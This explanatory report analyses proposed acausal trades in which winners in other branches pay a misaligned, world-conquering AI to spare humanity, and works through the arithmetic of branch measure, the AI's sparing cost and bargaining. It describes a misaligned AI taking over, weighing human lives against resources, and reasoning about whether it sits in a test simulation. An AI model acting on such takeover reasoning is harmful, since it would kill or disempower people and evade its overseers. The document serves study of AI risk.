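# The price of human survival in acausal bargains with a misaligned AI: the arithmetic

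## The proposed bargain and who proposed it

A misaligned AI here means one that has taken control of its world and pursues goals its makers did not want. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible and has no use for people except as material. People who fear such a takeover usually fear that it would kill everyone, because the AI could use the planet humans live on as raw material.

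A small literature, most of it on internet forums, offers one reason the AI might spare humans. In other versions of history, humans built advanced AI and kept control of their future. Those humans, and any aliens who did the same, are the winners. They would control the resources of a large part of the universe, and they might care enough about the people who lost to trade for their lives. The winners would make paperclips in their own world, and in exchange the AI would leave humans alive in its world. Whether the trade can happen depends on how common the winners are, how much they would offer, what the AI gives up by sparing anyone, and how much it cares about paperclips it will never see.

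### Branches, measure and trade without contact

In the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, when a quantum event could go two ways, both happen and history splits. A branch is one of the resulting histories. Forum posts often call it an "Everett branch", after Hugh Everett, the physicist who proposed the view. Someone who doubts many worlds can treat a branch as a possible history with a probability. Most of the calculations give the same results, although an AI may care less about worlds it considers merely possible.

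A branch's measure is the weight it gets when branches are added up or compared. If a quantum coin lands heads with a probability of nine tenths, the heads branches together have nine times the measure of the tails branches. To an AI that wants paperclips everywhere, a planet of paperclips in a branch with a tenth of the measure of its own branch is worth a tenth as much as one in its own. People use measure because simple counting may not be valid in an infinite universe. David Matolcsi (2024) acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the forum post that states the bargain most fully.

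The winners and the AI are in different branches, so they cannot communicate or affect each other. Acausal trade is an exchange between parties in this position, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does.

An everyday case that comes close is that of two estranged sisters, Anna and Beth, who live on different continents. Anna lives near their father's grave but cares about their mother's, while Beth lives near their mother's but cares about their father's. Anna weeds their father's grave because she knows Beth well enough to be sure that Beth is weeding their mother's, and that Beth would stop if she thought Anna was someone who didn't bother. Beth reasons the same way, so both graves stay tidy even though the sisters never write or visit to check. If either came to believe that the other would keep weeding regardless, she could stop, and the arrangement would end.

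The winners and the AI have to rely on prediction instead of long acquaintance. With superintelligent help, the winners could work out which AIs their own civilisation might have built by mistake, what each would have wanted, and which would have spared humans in the expectation of getting something in return. They then make paperclips only for the AIs that would have spared humans. The AI has read what humans wrote before it took over and can use this to estimate what the winners would do. Sparing humans does not cause the winners to make paperclips. But if the winners predict well, the AIs that spare humans are the ones they make paperclips for, so an AI that cares about the total across branches has a reason to spare humans.

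### Ten planets for one

In Matolcsi's version of the deal, humans who solve the alignment problem would settle much of the reachable universe, which is all the matter that a civilisation starting from Earth now could ever get to. They would give ten planets to an AI that had left one planet, Earth, to its humans.

Suppose humans won in one branch and a paperclip maximiser won in another of equal measure. If the AI spares Earth, it loses one planet's worth of paperclips in its own branch and gains ten in the humans' branch, a net gain of nine. If the AI's branch had five times the measure of the humans' branch, the ten planets would count as two and the AI would still gain. At ten times the measure, it would be indifferent (own arithmetic in each case).

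In Matolcsi's version, the winners simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and reward the simulated AIs that behave. The simulations are realistic enough that an AI which has just taken over cannot tell whether it is in one. He regards this as the same thing as acausal trade, but easier to think about.

Under the proposed bargain, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it never harms them later, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. All this has to happen before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. Afterwards it may take the rest of the universe. An AI that refuses can expect at best a server to run on. Matolcsi wants even that AI to be better off than if it had never existed, partly on moral grounds and partly so that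 the offer is not a threat.

He also lists what the AI would earn for different outcomes. If it leaves the humans alone, it earns the ten planets, minus a deduction proportional to the number of people it killed while taking power. It earns up to ten more for improving Earth in ways that the winners approve of and the inhabitants don't much object to. It earns two planets for the bare minimum, which is keeping some human population permanently alive and free or, if it has killed everyone's bodies, preserving their minds and running them as software. Matolcsi says he made up the figure of ten. The winners would decide the real number once they knew how likely their own success had been, and would give more if it had been unlikely.

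They would get only limited benefits in return. Everything beyond Earth would still go to the AI. The deductions for killing are also trivial compared with what an AI would gain by being the first to take over, so Matolcsi does not expect the offer to restrain an AI whose quickest route to power is to use weapons of mass destruction.

### Why both sides might want it

The paperclip maximiser's values are linear, meaning the billionth planet of paperclips is worth as much to it as the first, wherever the planet is. It would give up one planet for ten, or even for two. Many humans' values instead have diminishing marginal returns, so each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Someone who already has galaxies would hardly miss ten planets, and might give up many more to prevent the death of everybody on an Earth like the one they grew up on. The winners could therefore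 save something they prize by giving up resources they would barely miss, while the AI would give up only one planet among a vast number.

The trade depends on that difference. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of welfare, and may well think that each extra planet adds as much to it as the last. Matolcsi grants that the bargain is bad on this view, because ten planets that could have held flourishing lives are turned into paperclips to save one. He would still make the bargain, because part of him simply doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

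Nate Soares, the bargain's most persistent critic, doubts that the winners would choose to make it. Matolcsi's post quotes his guess that one big universe holds more than twice as much fun as two small ones, since people enjoy themselves more in company. On those values, giving away planets loses more than a proportional share of the fun. Matolcsi answers that the deal does not need everyone's consent. People who agree with Matolcsi could contribute from their own share, provided that the future leaves individuals any resources of their own. That seems right if the bargain really requires only some planets. The answer would be much weaker if the bargain required a large part of the winners' universe, because a sympathetic minority could not supply that much.

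The winners might not still feel this way. A promise made today cannot bind people who have long since survived, and one commenter under the post compared it to a child vowing to spend an adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that someone who had solemnly promised as a child to spend one part in a hundred million of the fortune that way would probably keep his word. The other side objected that a rich adult today hardly notices such a sum because he soon runs out of useful ways to spend money, whereas future utilitarians, spending on what they value for its own sake, would feel the loss of every part.

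### From a threat to an offer

Rolf Nelson proposed the idea, in the form of a threat, in a 2007 message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Matolcsi knows of no earlier statement of it. Nelson imagined that the year 2040 brings either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson proposed making a public promise in advance. If the friendly AI came, he would later ask it to create a copy of the rogue one, with the same beliefs and observations, and let the copy run up to the moment of decision. He would shut the copy down before it finished the calculation if it tried to destroy mankind, but let it finish harmlessly if it relented. The real rogue AI, having read the promise on the internet, could not be sure that it was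 not the copy.

Nelson also proposed a more ambitious version. The friendly AI would work out afterward which promise would have best deterred the rogue AI, and Nelson would then act as if he had made that promise all along.

The size of the offer hardly matters here, because an AI that wants one finite calculation needs few resources to be completely satisfied, and Nelson could offer it everything it wanted. That December, in *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a post on his own blog, he listed six ways the plan might fail, which concern the AI's reasoning and goals. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. He judged the chance of success small but not negligible, and thought the plan worth trying given the stakes.

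Other people raised the issue of resources. Michael Vassar suggested in a comment on the post that an AI might measure outcomes as fractions of the most it could obtain, in which case a small share of the available resources would mean little to it. Nelson was not sure what Vassar meant. Nelson also passed on an email correspondent's point that the winners might not credibly have the resources to simulate a given AI, particularly one that deliberately used up computing power to probe the limits of its world.

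Nelson soon found a philosophical precedent. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), another post on the blog, cites Elga's 2004 paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief". In the paper, a villain must decide what to do when he may be a duplicate facing torture. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but admitted he was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not give in if he were in that position himself.

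Others later turned Nelson's deterrent into cooperation between the friendly and the rogue AI, which is much closer to a trade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "anthropic capture".

In 2022 Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". He was responding to people who thought that a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner would leave humanity a few stars out of a general habit of cooperation. He argued that a paperclip maximiser cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips, so someone would have to offer it enough paperclips in return for the stars.

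In his September 2024 reply, Matolcsi agrees that nobody can get half the universe from an AI by giving up less than half, and that humans cannot compensate the AI with resources it has just given them. He also opposes threats. But he objects that these points don't rule out an offer of ten planets for one, made by humans in branches where they solved alignment in the ordinary way. A reader had made nearly the same proposal to Soares in the comments on the 2022 post, and Soares had conceded, grudgingly by Matolcsi's account, that it might work.

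The thread under Matolcsi's post continued into October 2024 and contains most of the published numbers on the subject, nearly all of them guesses. Matolcsi and Soares came close to agreeing on the basic point. Soares restated the proposal there without the simulations, which he thought were unnecessary. In his version, the surviving parts of humanity offer to spend a larger fraction of their universe on the AI's goals if it spends a smaller fraction of its own on theirs, with an adjustment for how much reality each side has. He does not dispute that an offer would be real if it were worth more to the AI than what it would give up by sparing humans, but he doubts that the survivors have enough resources to make one. He thinks that branches where the same people survive make up very little of reality, that more distant survivors have too many lost populations to look after, and that other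 bidders would want the AI's last planet for their own purposes. He suspects that if the survivors could make such an offer at all, it would take nearly everything they had.

Matolcsi largely accepted the restatement. He agreed that an AI that maximises expected paperclips would have reason to take the deal without any simulations, but kept them for a less sophisticated AI that would believe in a simulator more readily than in a distant trading partner. Soares still objected to his description of the result. If anyone buys humanity's survival, Soares expects it to be some coalition of kind aliens, with humans contributing nothing. Matolcsi replied that a human decision to pay, in the branches where humans win, is evidence that others in the same position would pay too, so the decision contributes to humanity's survival.

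## The condition under which both sides gain

Soares and Matolcsi still disagree about whether any survivors could have the resources to make an offer that the AI would accept. A few lines of algebra with seven quantities show what this depends on. The derivation and arithmetic are this report's own, except for figures attributed to a named writer.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
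|---|---|---|---|
| r | branch ratio | measure of the winners' branches divided by the measure of the branches lost to misaligned AI | varies |
| s | payment share | fraction of their resources that the winners spend on the AI's goals | to be found |
| S | budget | the most that the winners can or will spend, as a fraction of their resources | 10⁻⁶ |
| c | sparing cost | fraction of its attainable resources that the AI gives up by leaving humans alive | 10⁻⁸ |
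| v | distance discount | what a unit of resources in another branch is worth to the AI, relative to a unit in its own | 1 |
| q | reliability | probability, as the AI judges it, that the winners pay if it spares humans and don't pay if it doesn't | 1 |
| w | worth of a saved Earth | largest fraction of a universe that the winners would give up to save one lost Earth of equal measure | 10⁻⁶ |

The example takes its value of c, one part in a hundred million, from Matolcsi, who thinks the AI would lose at most that much if sparing humans delayed its expansion by a year. Setting q and v to 1 means the AI trusts the winners completely and values a paperclip in their branch as much as one in its own. The millionths for S and w are only illustrations. The algebra also assumes that every branch has the same amount of reachable resources and that the AI's values are linear.

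The branch ratio, r, is the winners' measure divided by the misaligned AIs' measure, so it differs from the winners' share of the total. If the winners have half of the total measure, r is 1. If they have a tenth, r is one ninth. When the winners' share is very small, the difference hardly matters.

### What the AI needs

Give the lost branches a measure of 1, so that the winners' branches have a measure of r. An AI that spares humans gives up a fraction c of its universe. In return it gets a fraction s of a universe in branches with measure r, which amounts to r·s. It then multiplies this by v, because the paperclips are somewhere else, and by q, because sparing humans may make no difference to whether it gets them. Sparing humans pays if

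r·s·q·v ≥ c

Dividing both sides by r·q·v gives the lowest payment the AI would accept:

s = c/(r·q·v)

The reliability q is the chance that the payment depends on how the AI behaves, as Anna's weeding depends on Beth's. This differs from the chance that the AI gets paid. An AI that was certain of payment whatever it did would have no reason to spare anyone, so its q would be zero, as it would be for an AI that was certain of getting nothing.

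In the example, if winners and losers have equal measure, the winners must give the AI at least 10⁻⁸ of their universe, the same fraction that the AI gives up. With one winner to nine losers, this minimum rises to 9 × 10⁻⁸. If the AI also thought there was only an even chance that its behaviour affected what the winners gave, q would be one half and the minimum would double to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

Matolcsi's simulations lead to the same condition. Suppose the winners run N simulations, each with one young AI in it, and give a fraction k of their universe to each AI that spares humans. If a simulated AI counts for as much as a real one in the same branch, there are N·r simulated AIs for every real one. An AI that spares humans gives up c if it is real and receives k if it is simulated, so an AI that can't tell which it is gains by sparing them if N·r·k ≥ c. The winners give away N·k in total, which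 is s, so the condition becomes r·s ≥ c, the one above with q and v set to 1.

The number of simulations therefore matters only if it changes the total reward. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi agrees that an AI maximising expected value would be indifferent between a million simulations that give it ten planets each and one that gives it ten million. He still prefers running a million simulations, because the high odds of being in a simulation might sway a less sophisticated AI.

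### What the winners need

The winners spend a fraction s of their universe to save a lost Earth. By definition, they would give up at most w for an Earth with the same measure as their own branch. But the lost Earth has 1/r times the measure of their branch. If they count saved Earths by measure, they value it at w/r, and they gain as long as

s < w/r

If there are nine losers for every winner, for instance, one winner's payment saves the people of nine Earths, so the winner should be willing to pay nine times as much as it would to save one. This assumes that winners predict well enough to avoid paying AIs that killed everyone. Mistaken payments would lower the most a winner should be willing to pay.

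A deal clears when some payment leaves both sides better off by their own values. For that, the least the AI accepts must be below the most the winners would pay:

c/(r·q·v) < w/r

Both sides of this inequality contain 1/r, so r drops out:

w·q·v > c

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the winners value a saved Earth, how far the AI discounts the offer, and how much the AI gives up by sparing humans, but not on how rare the winners are. In the example, w is a hundred times c, so the trade is worth making at any branch ratio.

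The winners also have to be able to pay. The lowest payment the AI accepts must fit within their budget S, which requires

r·S·q·v ≥ c

With a budget of one millionth and a cost of 10⁻⁸, the winners need a branch ratio r of at least 1 in 100 for both sides to gain. If they were willing to spend everything they had, they would need an r of at least 10⁻⁸.

### Why rarity makes winners poor

Suppose a vaccine costs five pounds a dose, and each dose saves a child. If a town has a hundred children and a hundred donors, each donor pays five pounds. If it has only one donor, that donor needs five hundred pounds to vaccinate every child. Each dose is as good a purchase as before, but the donor may run out of money.

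The winners are in the donor's position. The price per lost Earth, in measure-weighted resources, is always c/(q·v). When winners are rare, each must cover more lost Earths, and a worthwhile trade can require more resources than a winner has. The table shows this for the example.

| Branch ratio r | Least the AI accepts | Most the winners would pay, counting by measure | Within a budget of one millionth? |
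|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| 1/9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| 1/100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | only just |
| 10⁻⁸ | the whole universe | 100 universes | no |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 universes | 1,000 universes | no |

In every row the winners' limit is a hundred times the AI's. In the last row the AI would need ten universes for each one the winners have, so the winners could not give it enough even if they gave up everything.

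The winners' limits in the last rows shouldn't be taken literally. With diminishing returns, people's willingness to make a small sacrifice can't be scaled up to sacrificing a whole universe. In the model, the budget S has to stop the winners before that point.

The winners might also not care in proportion to measure. Someone might be willing to give a millionth of the universe to save "the Earth that lost", and care no more after learning that the lost Earth has a thousand times the measure of their own. Their limit would stay at w instead of rising to w/r. The condition for a deal would become r·w·q·v > c, and rarity would then make the trade a bad one. I expect most people are somewhere in between. Nine lost Earths seem clearly worse than one, but few people would care a billion times as much about a billion of them.

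A budget too small to save every lost Earth might still save some. The AI could toss a quantum coin and spare humans only in some of its branches. If it spared them in a tenth of its branches, it would give up only a tenth as much, so a linear AI would accept a tenth of the payment. With r at 10⁻⁹, the winners could save a tenth of the lost Earths by measure if they offered everything, and one in ten million if they offered a millionth.

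### The published models in the same terms

Most of the calculations in the exchange are versions of the two conditions above with q and v equal to 1, though the writers rarely use the same symbols and several count in planets.

Soares used the budget condition in 2022, in the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. A reader had suggested that the branches where humans succeed should have comparable weight to those where they fail, which would make r close to 1. Soares replied that humanity might be 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory, in which case the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the losers even if they traded away all their matter. This is the budget condition with S = 1 and r = 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. He later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly where a whole universe stops being enough to buy one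 star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

In the 2024 thread, Soares stated the condition more generally. Suppose humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers the AI 1/Y of its universe. Soares accepts that the offer is worth something if 1/(X·Y) of a universe is more than the AI would give up by preserving the humans. Here 1/Y is s, and 1/X is close to r when survivors are rare, so his test is approximately r·s > c. It is a little too strict when survivors are common, because 1/X is their share of the whole. If they have half of reality, 1/X is one half but r is 1. This factor of two makes little difference when the other quantities are uncertain by factors of thousands.

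Soares then asks how many better offers the AI would get. He guesses that X and Y are large enough for humanity's offer to have little effect. The simplest way to put a rival offer into the model is to raise c. If another bidder would offer the AI three planets' worth of paperclips for Earth, the AI gives up that much by sparing humans, even if it could itself make only one planet's worth out of Earth.

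Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who defended much of Matolcsi's case in the thread, described to Soares an offer in which the AI would give up less than a hundred-millionth of the universe it controls and gain, in expectation, a millionth of a universe elsewhere. He assumed that the two universes had equal measure, so r is 1, c is at most 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain r·s·q·v is 10⁻⁶. The AI therefore gains at least a hundred times what it gives up. Greenblatt said he had made the gain large to avoid an argument about whether it was enough, and that a much smaller one would probably be sufficient.

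He made a more cautious calculation elsewhere in the thread. If civilisations of evolved beings get about 1% of the total measure, and will give up a millionth of their resources to save others from being killed, the AI can expect about a hundred-millionth of a universe. In the terms used here, r is about 1/100 and s is 10⁻⁶. If sparing humans uses 10⁻⁸ of a universe, as in the example, the AI gains almost nothing. In the generous version of the offer, where r is 1, the AI receives a hundred times what it gives up. Lowering r to 1/100 removes that margin.

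Matolcsi did a similar calculation using people's shares of the universe. If everyone alive today got an equal share, eighty people's shares would cover a cost of one part in a hundred million. That is s = c, the minimum payment when r is 1. He added that somewhat more people would have to contribute, because the chance of solving alignment may be below a half and the AI should get a margin. If r is one ninth, the minimum payment requires the shares of about 720 people.

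Another commenter estimated the chance that humans create an aligned AI at 10%, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that humans who succeed would have to give ten planets of paperclips for each planet of humans. The calculation works in planets as well as in fractions of a universe, because only the ratio of s to c matters. A 10% share of the measure makes r one ninth, so the AI breaks even at nine planets and gains slightly at ten. If the chance were 1%, it would break even at ninety-nine. The successful humans could easily give up either amount, provided that the AI really gives up only one planet by sparing humans.

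The comment that opens "Two can play this game" raises the apparent objection that an AI which has taken over could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that sparing humans is unnecessary. Suppose humans have a tiny chance p of winning and run n simulations when they do. The AI wins in far more branches, so it needs only about n·p/p′ simulations to keep its younger self roughly 1 − p′ confident that it is free to pursue its goals. If p is one in a million and humans run a billion simulations, the AI could keep its younger self about 99% confident with a hundred thousand simulations.

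This would be a serious problem for a plan that relied on the AI's confusion about where it is, but it does much less damage to an offer of payment, because the AI's simulations of itself produce no extra paperclips and don't change the r·s·q·v it would lose by killing everyone. The commenter seems to agree, doubting that the contest of simulations would be necessary and suggesting that a sensible AI would do whatever led to the most paperclips overall. On this account, stopping the AI from killing everyone would cost humanity on the order of c/p. When p is small, c/p is almost equal to r, so this is again the AI's lowest acceptable payment.

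The same comment illustrates the result a second way, with Alice and Bob disputing a chocolate pie. Alice would win a fight with probability 1 − p, so they may settle by giving Bob a slice on the order of p and Alice the rest. In terms of branches, Bob gives up the whole pie where he would have won and gets a small slice where he would have lost. This is the budget condition with S = 1, where winners who spend everything can cover a cost of up to r. The commenter writes that if humanity's slice is enough to preserve it for only a year instead of a billion years, it gets only a year, and has no view on which is closer to the truth.

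Greenblatt replied that even a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep humans from being killed. The two of them can agree on the formula and still expect quite different outcomes, because it doesn't specify how large p is or how much a given share of resources will achieve.

### Who keeps the surplus

Both sides gain if the AI receives any share of the winners' universe between the two limits. These limits can be far apart. In the example with r at 1, the AI would accept 10⁻⁸ and the winners would give up to 10⁻⁶, a hundred times as much. The two sides may therefore disagree widely about the size of the share, even though both want a deal.

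The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a standard way to choose a price in such cases. It picks the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The AI gains r·s·q·v − c, and the winners gain w − r·s. Multiplying the two and finding the maximum gives

s = ½ × [c/(r·q·v) + w/r]

which is halfway between the limits. The bicycle sells for £505. The winners in the example pay about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of their universe, around fifty times the least that the AI would accept.

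When the limits are this far apart, the AI's own cost hardly affects the price. If c fell to a tenth of its value in the example, the halfway price would fall by less than 1%, but if w doubled, the price would almost double. Winners who care a great deal about the lost Earths would therefore pay a high price for them, even if sparing humans costs the AI very little, and they could hardly hide how much they care from an AI that predicts them well.

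Splitting the surplus evenly can also require more than the winners can offer. With one winner to nine losers, the halfway price is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times the millionth they have available. The deal can still go through if the AI accepts the whole millionth, which is eleven times its minimum. If the AI insisted on the halfway price, it would get nothing and the humans would die, even though both sides could have gained.

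Matolcsi and Greenblatt mostly avoid the issue by letting the winners decide how much to offer. Matolcsi wants them to offer much more than the AI gives up, and Greenblatt's offer is a hundred times what it gives up. That seems reasonable if the AI accepts any offer that leaves it better off. But an AI might refuse, as a policy, any offer that gives it only a small part of the surplus. Winners who predicted this would have to raise their offer, or adopt their own policy of never offering much more than the minimum.

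The winners and the AI can't exchange offers or see when the other is about to walk away, so each has to work out alone what split the other would accept. A rule like Nash's would help if both sides arrived at it independently. If they arrived at different rules, the trade could fail even though many splits would benefit both. An AI that foresaw this risk would have to lower its estimate of q.

The pie comment doesn't settle the price either, because it gives the size of Bob's slice only as "of the order of p". That leaves a constant factor unspecified, which could easily include a factor of fifty.

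### Counting in orders of magnitude

The budget condition multiplies four quantities and compares the result with a fifth. Nobody knows any of the five with much precision, and guesses at some of them differ by many powers of ten. It is easier to add up the powers of ten than to multiply the quantities themselves. Taking logarithms to base 10, the winners can pay if

log r + log S + log q + log v − log c ≥ 0

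With r at 1/100 and the other values from the example, the sum is −2 − 6 + 0 + 0 + 8 = 0. With r at 1, the sum is 2, which leaves a margin of two orders of magnitude. That margin would disappear if q and v both fell to one tenth. With r at 10⁻⁹, the sum is −7, and the winners would need a budget ten million times as large, which would be ten of their universes.

When the condition is written this way, a tenfold error in r moves the total by as much as a tenfold error in S or c. There is no point in arguing over whether r is 1/9 or 1/10 while estimates of another quantity differ by a factor of a million.

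It also shows how quickly errors build up. If each of the five guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be off by as much as five orders of magnitude. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a typical combined error would be about 2.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 170, which is still more than the hundredfold margin in Greenblatt's offer.

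Ordinary averages can be misleading here. Suppose r is equally likely to be one tenth or 10⁻⁹. With a budget of one millionth, the winners have ten times what they need in the first case and a ten-millionth of it in the second, so the budget has an even chance of being enough. Using the average r, about one twentieth, would make it seem that they have five times what they need.

Which figure matters depends on what the AI knows when it decides. An AI that is as uncertain as we are and cares only about expected paperclips would use the average and take the deal. An AI that had worked out the true value of r would accept in one case and refuse in the other. Soares's warning that a 20% chance of survival is different from survival in 20% of branches applies here. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance because they can't tell whether we survive in almost all branches or almost none, and a superintelligent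 AI might be able to tell.

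## What sparing humans costs the AI

The example so far has set the sparing cost, c, at 10⁻⁸, Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay. Other assumptions put c anywhere from below 10⁻²⁰ to a third or more, and the least the AI would accept changes in proportion to c. Nearly all of this spread comes from differing assumptions about how long sparing humans would delay the AI and how much danger it would put the AI in. The matter and energy that humans need add almost nothing to c, because the AI has a universe to draw on.

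### Sunlight and matter

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would probably build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts a price on the gap in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth's radius R is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and its distance d from the Sun is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR² on a sphere of area 4πd², so it intercepts this share of the light:

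(R/d)²/4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare the money, but that gives him no reason to hand it to a stranger. Yudkowsky was answering people who expect a superintelligence to spare Earth because the solar system is so large. He also doubts that humans could earn their sunlight by working for the AI, because it could probably use the same light to produce more of what it wants than they could.

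Both points seem right, but neither rules out the bargain. The winners' offer would give the AI a reason to leave the gap, and it would then matter how much the AI gives up by leaving it.

In the comments on the forum copy of *The Sun is big*, one reader objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. Another wrote a speech in which a future AI turns humanity down because every earlier generation of AI models would then want an Earth too. Granting all those requests out of kindness would take a lot of resources. This is less of a problem in a trade, since each earlier generation would also need somebody to compensate the AI on its behalf.

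Yudkowsky's figure assumes that the gap follows Earth around its orbit, with collectors turning aside at the right moment. A simpler design would leave a permanent ring of the swarm empty. A ring as wide as Earth appears from the Sun takes up R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the moving gap.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point. It is really a wide disc, so a swarm as close in as Mercury's orbit would have to leave about 0.7% of itself empty for Earth to see the whole Sun all year round. Other collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth. The AI would also have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from the planet. (The ring calculations are own arithmetic, as are the conversions below.)

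None of this matters much to an AI that can leave the solar system. The reachable universe holds at least 10²¹ stars, so each share of the Sun is at least 10²¹ times smaller as a share of everything the AI could get.

| What the AI leaves to humans | Share of the Sun | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 800 gigawatts, enough to run eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
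| Earth's sunlight, through a moving gap | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its output | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Earth's own matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of its mass | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| A fixed ring, treating the Sun as a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of its output | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| A fixed ring that shows Earth the whole Sun | 7 × 10⁻³ of its output | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| The whole Sun | all of it | 10⁻²¹ |

The 800 gigawatts in the first row is Yudkowsky's figure, based on 100 watts per person. It covers only the energy human bodies use, and growing food would take far more.

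The last row allows for an AI that wants the Sun itself. The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out that the maximum number of calculations a computer can do each second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum post, starts from this limit. An AI that wants to compute as much as possible would therefore want the Sun's mass as well as its light, and the post predicts that machines will consume at least half of the Sun within 10,000 years. Humans on Earth would then need an artificial replacement for sunlight. If the AI left the Sun alone instead, it would give up one star in 10²¹.

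Soares has raised a different use for Earth, burning the living things on it for energy. He recalls that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the sum for years. On that figure, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, or as the Sun puts out in 0.4 milliseconds. That would be negligible to a finished Dyson swarm. But Soares was thinking of an AI that is just starting out, for which a burst of energy might speed up everything that follows and bring more galaxies within reach, so the AI's main loss from sparing the biosphere is time.

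### What a year is worth

Because space is expanding, a probe that leaves today at close to the speed of light can reach some galaxies that a probe leaving next year will never catch. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord separates the part of the universe that a civilisation can affect from the parts it can only observe. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi uses Ord's estimate that about three galaxies pass out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

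The two numbers are roughly consistent. If three galaxies are one part in five billion of the total, the total is 15 billion, and the usual estimate is around 20 billion. The AI therefore loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total by waiting a year and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ by waiting a month. It would have to wait fifty years to lose 10⁻⁸.

These fractions are small, but the total is very large. With 10²¹ stars in reach, the AI loses about 6,000 stars for every second it waits. It loses as much by waiting a fifth of a millisecond as by giving up the Sun, and ten Earth-sized planets would compensate it for only about five billionths of a second of delay. Matolcsi's original offer of ten planets for one is therefore far too low if sparing humans causes any delay. He recognises this and would have the winners compensate the AI for the delay as well.

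Delay also wastes starlight. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year of waiting wastes one part in five billion of its remaining light, the same rate at which galaxies move out of reach. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun and use up a smaller share of their fuel each year, so wasted starlight at most roughly doubles the loss from delay.

### If aliens are also expanding

The AI would lose more by waiting a year if it had rival civilisations. If aliens are spreading towards us, the AI's territory will end where it meets theirs, and each year of delay moves that border closer to Earth. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken Earth. He concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million by waiting a year.

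A simple calculation gives a slightly higher figure. Suppose that aliens are approaching from all sides and would reach Earth in A years if nobody here did anything. The AI goes out to meet them at the same speed. If it leaves at once, it travels for half of A years before the two fronts meet. If it leaves T years late, it travels for half of A − T years. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction it loses by waiting is

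1 − ((A − T)/A)³ ≈ 3T/A

If aliens 100 million light years away set out now at close to the speed of light, A is 100 million. The AI's loss from a year's delay is then 3 × 10⁻⁸, three times Matolcsi's limit of 10⁻⁸. To keep the loss within that limit, the aliens would have to be at least 300 million years from arriving.

The formula depends on when the aliens would arrive, and so on both when they set out and how far away they started. If they started 100 million light years away but left 90 million years ago, A is only 10 million and the loss per year is 3 × 10⁻⁷. We would be unlikely to live so soon before their arrival, since nobody has arrived in billions of years. If they are coming from only one side, the loss is smaller. Matolcsi's figure, which he presents as an upper bound, is a fair estimate if the universe is crowded and about fifty times too high if it is empty.

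Close neighbours also reduce the total that the AI could win. A border 50 million light years out encloses only several hundred galaxies, so the AI would lose about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its attainable resources by giving up the Sun, instead of 10⁻²¹. That is still far less than it would lose from a year's delay. Winners in similar branches would have the same neighbours, so their resources would shrink too and the bargain would be much the same.

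### How long the delay would be

Sparing humans delays an AI's expansion if the fastest way to build its first factories would kill people. Matolcsi thinks the best plan for an AI that disregarded human life might be to turn the whole Earth into an industrial base for making probes, which would leave the planet uninhabitable.

Waste heat limits how much industry an AI can run on Earth while sparing humans. If machines on Earth used 1% as much power as the planet receives from the Sun, or about a hundred times as much as humanity uses today, they would warm the surface by roughly 0.7°C. An AI that spares humans has to stop somewhere near that point and put the rest of its industry in space, while an AI that doesn't care about them can keep growing on Earth until the oceans boil.

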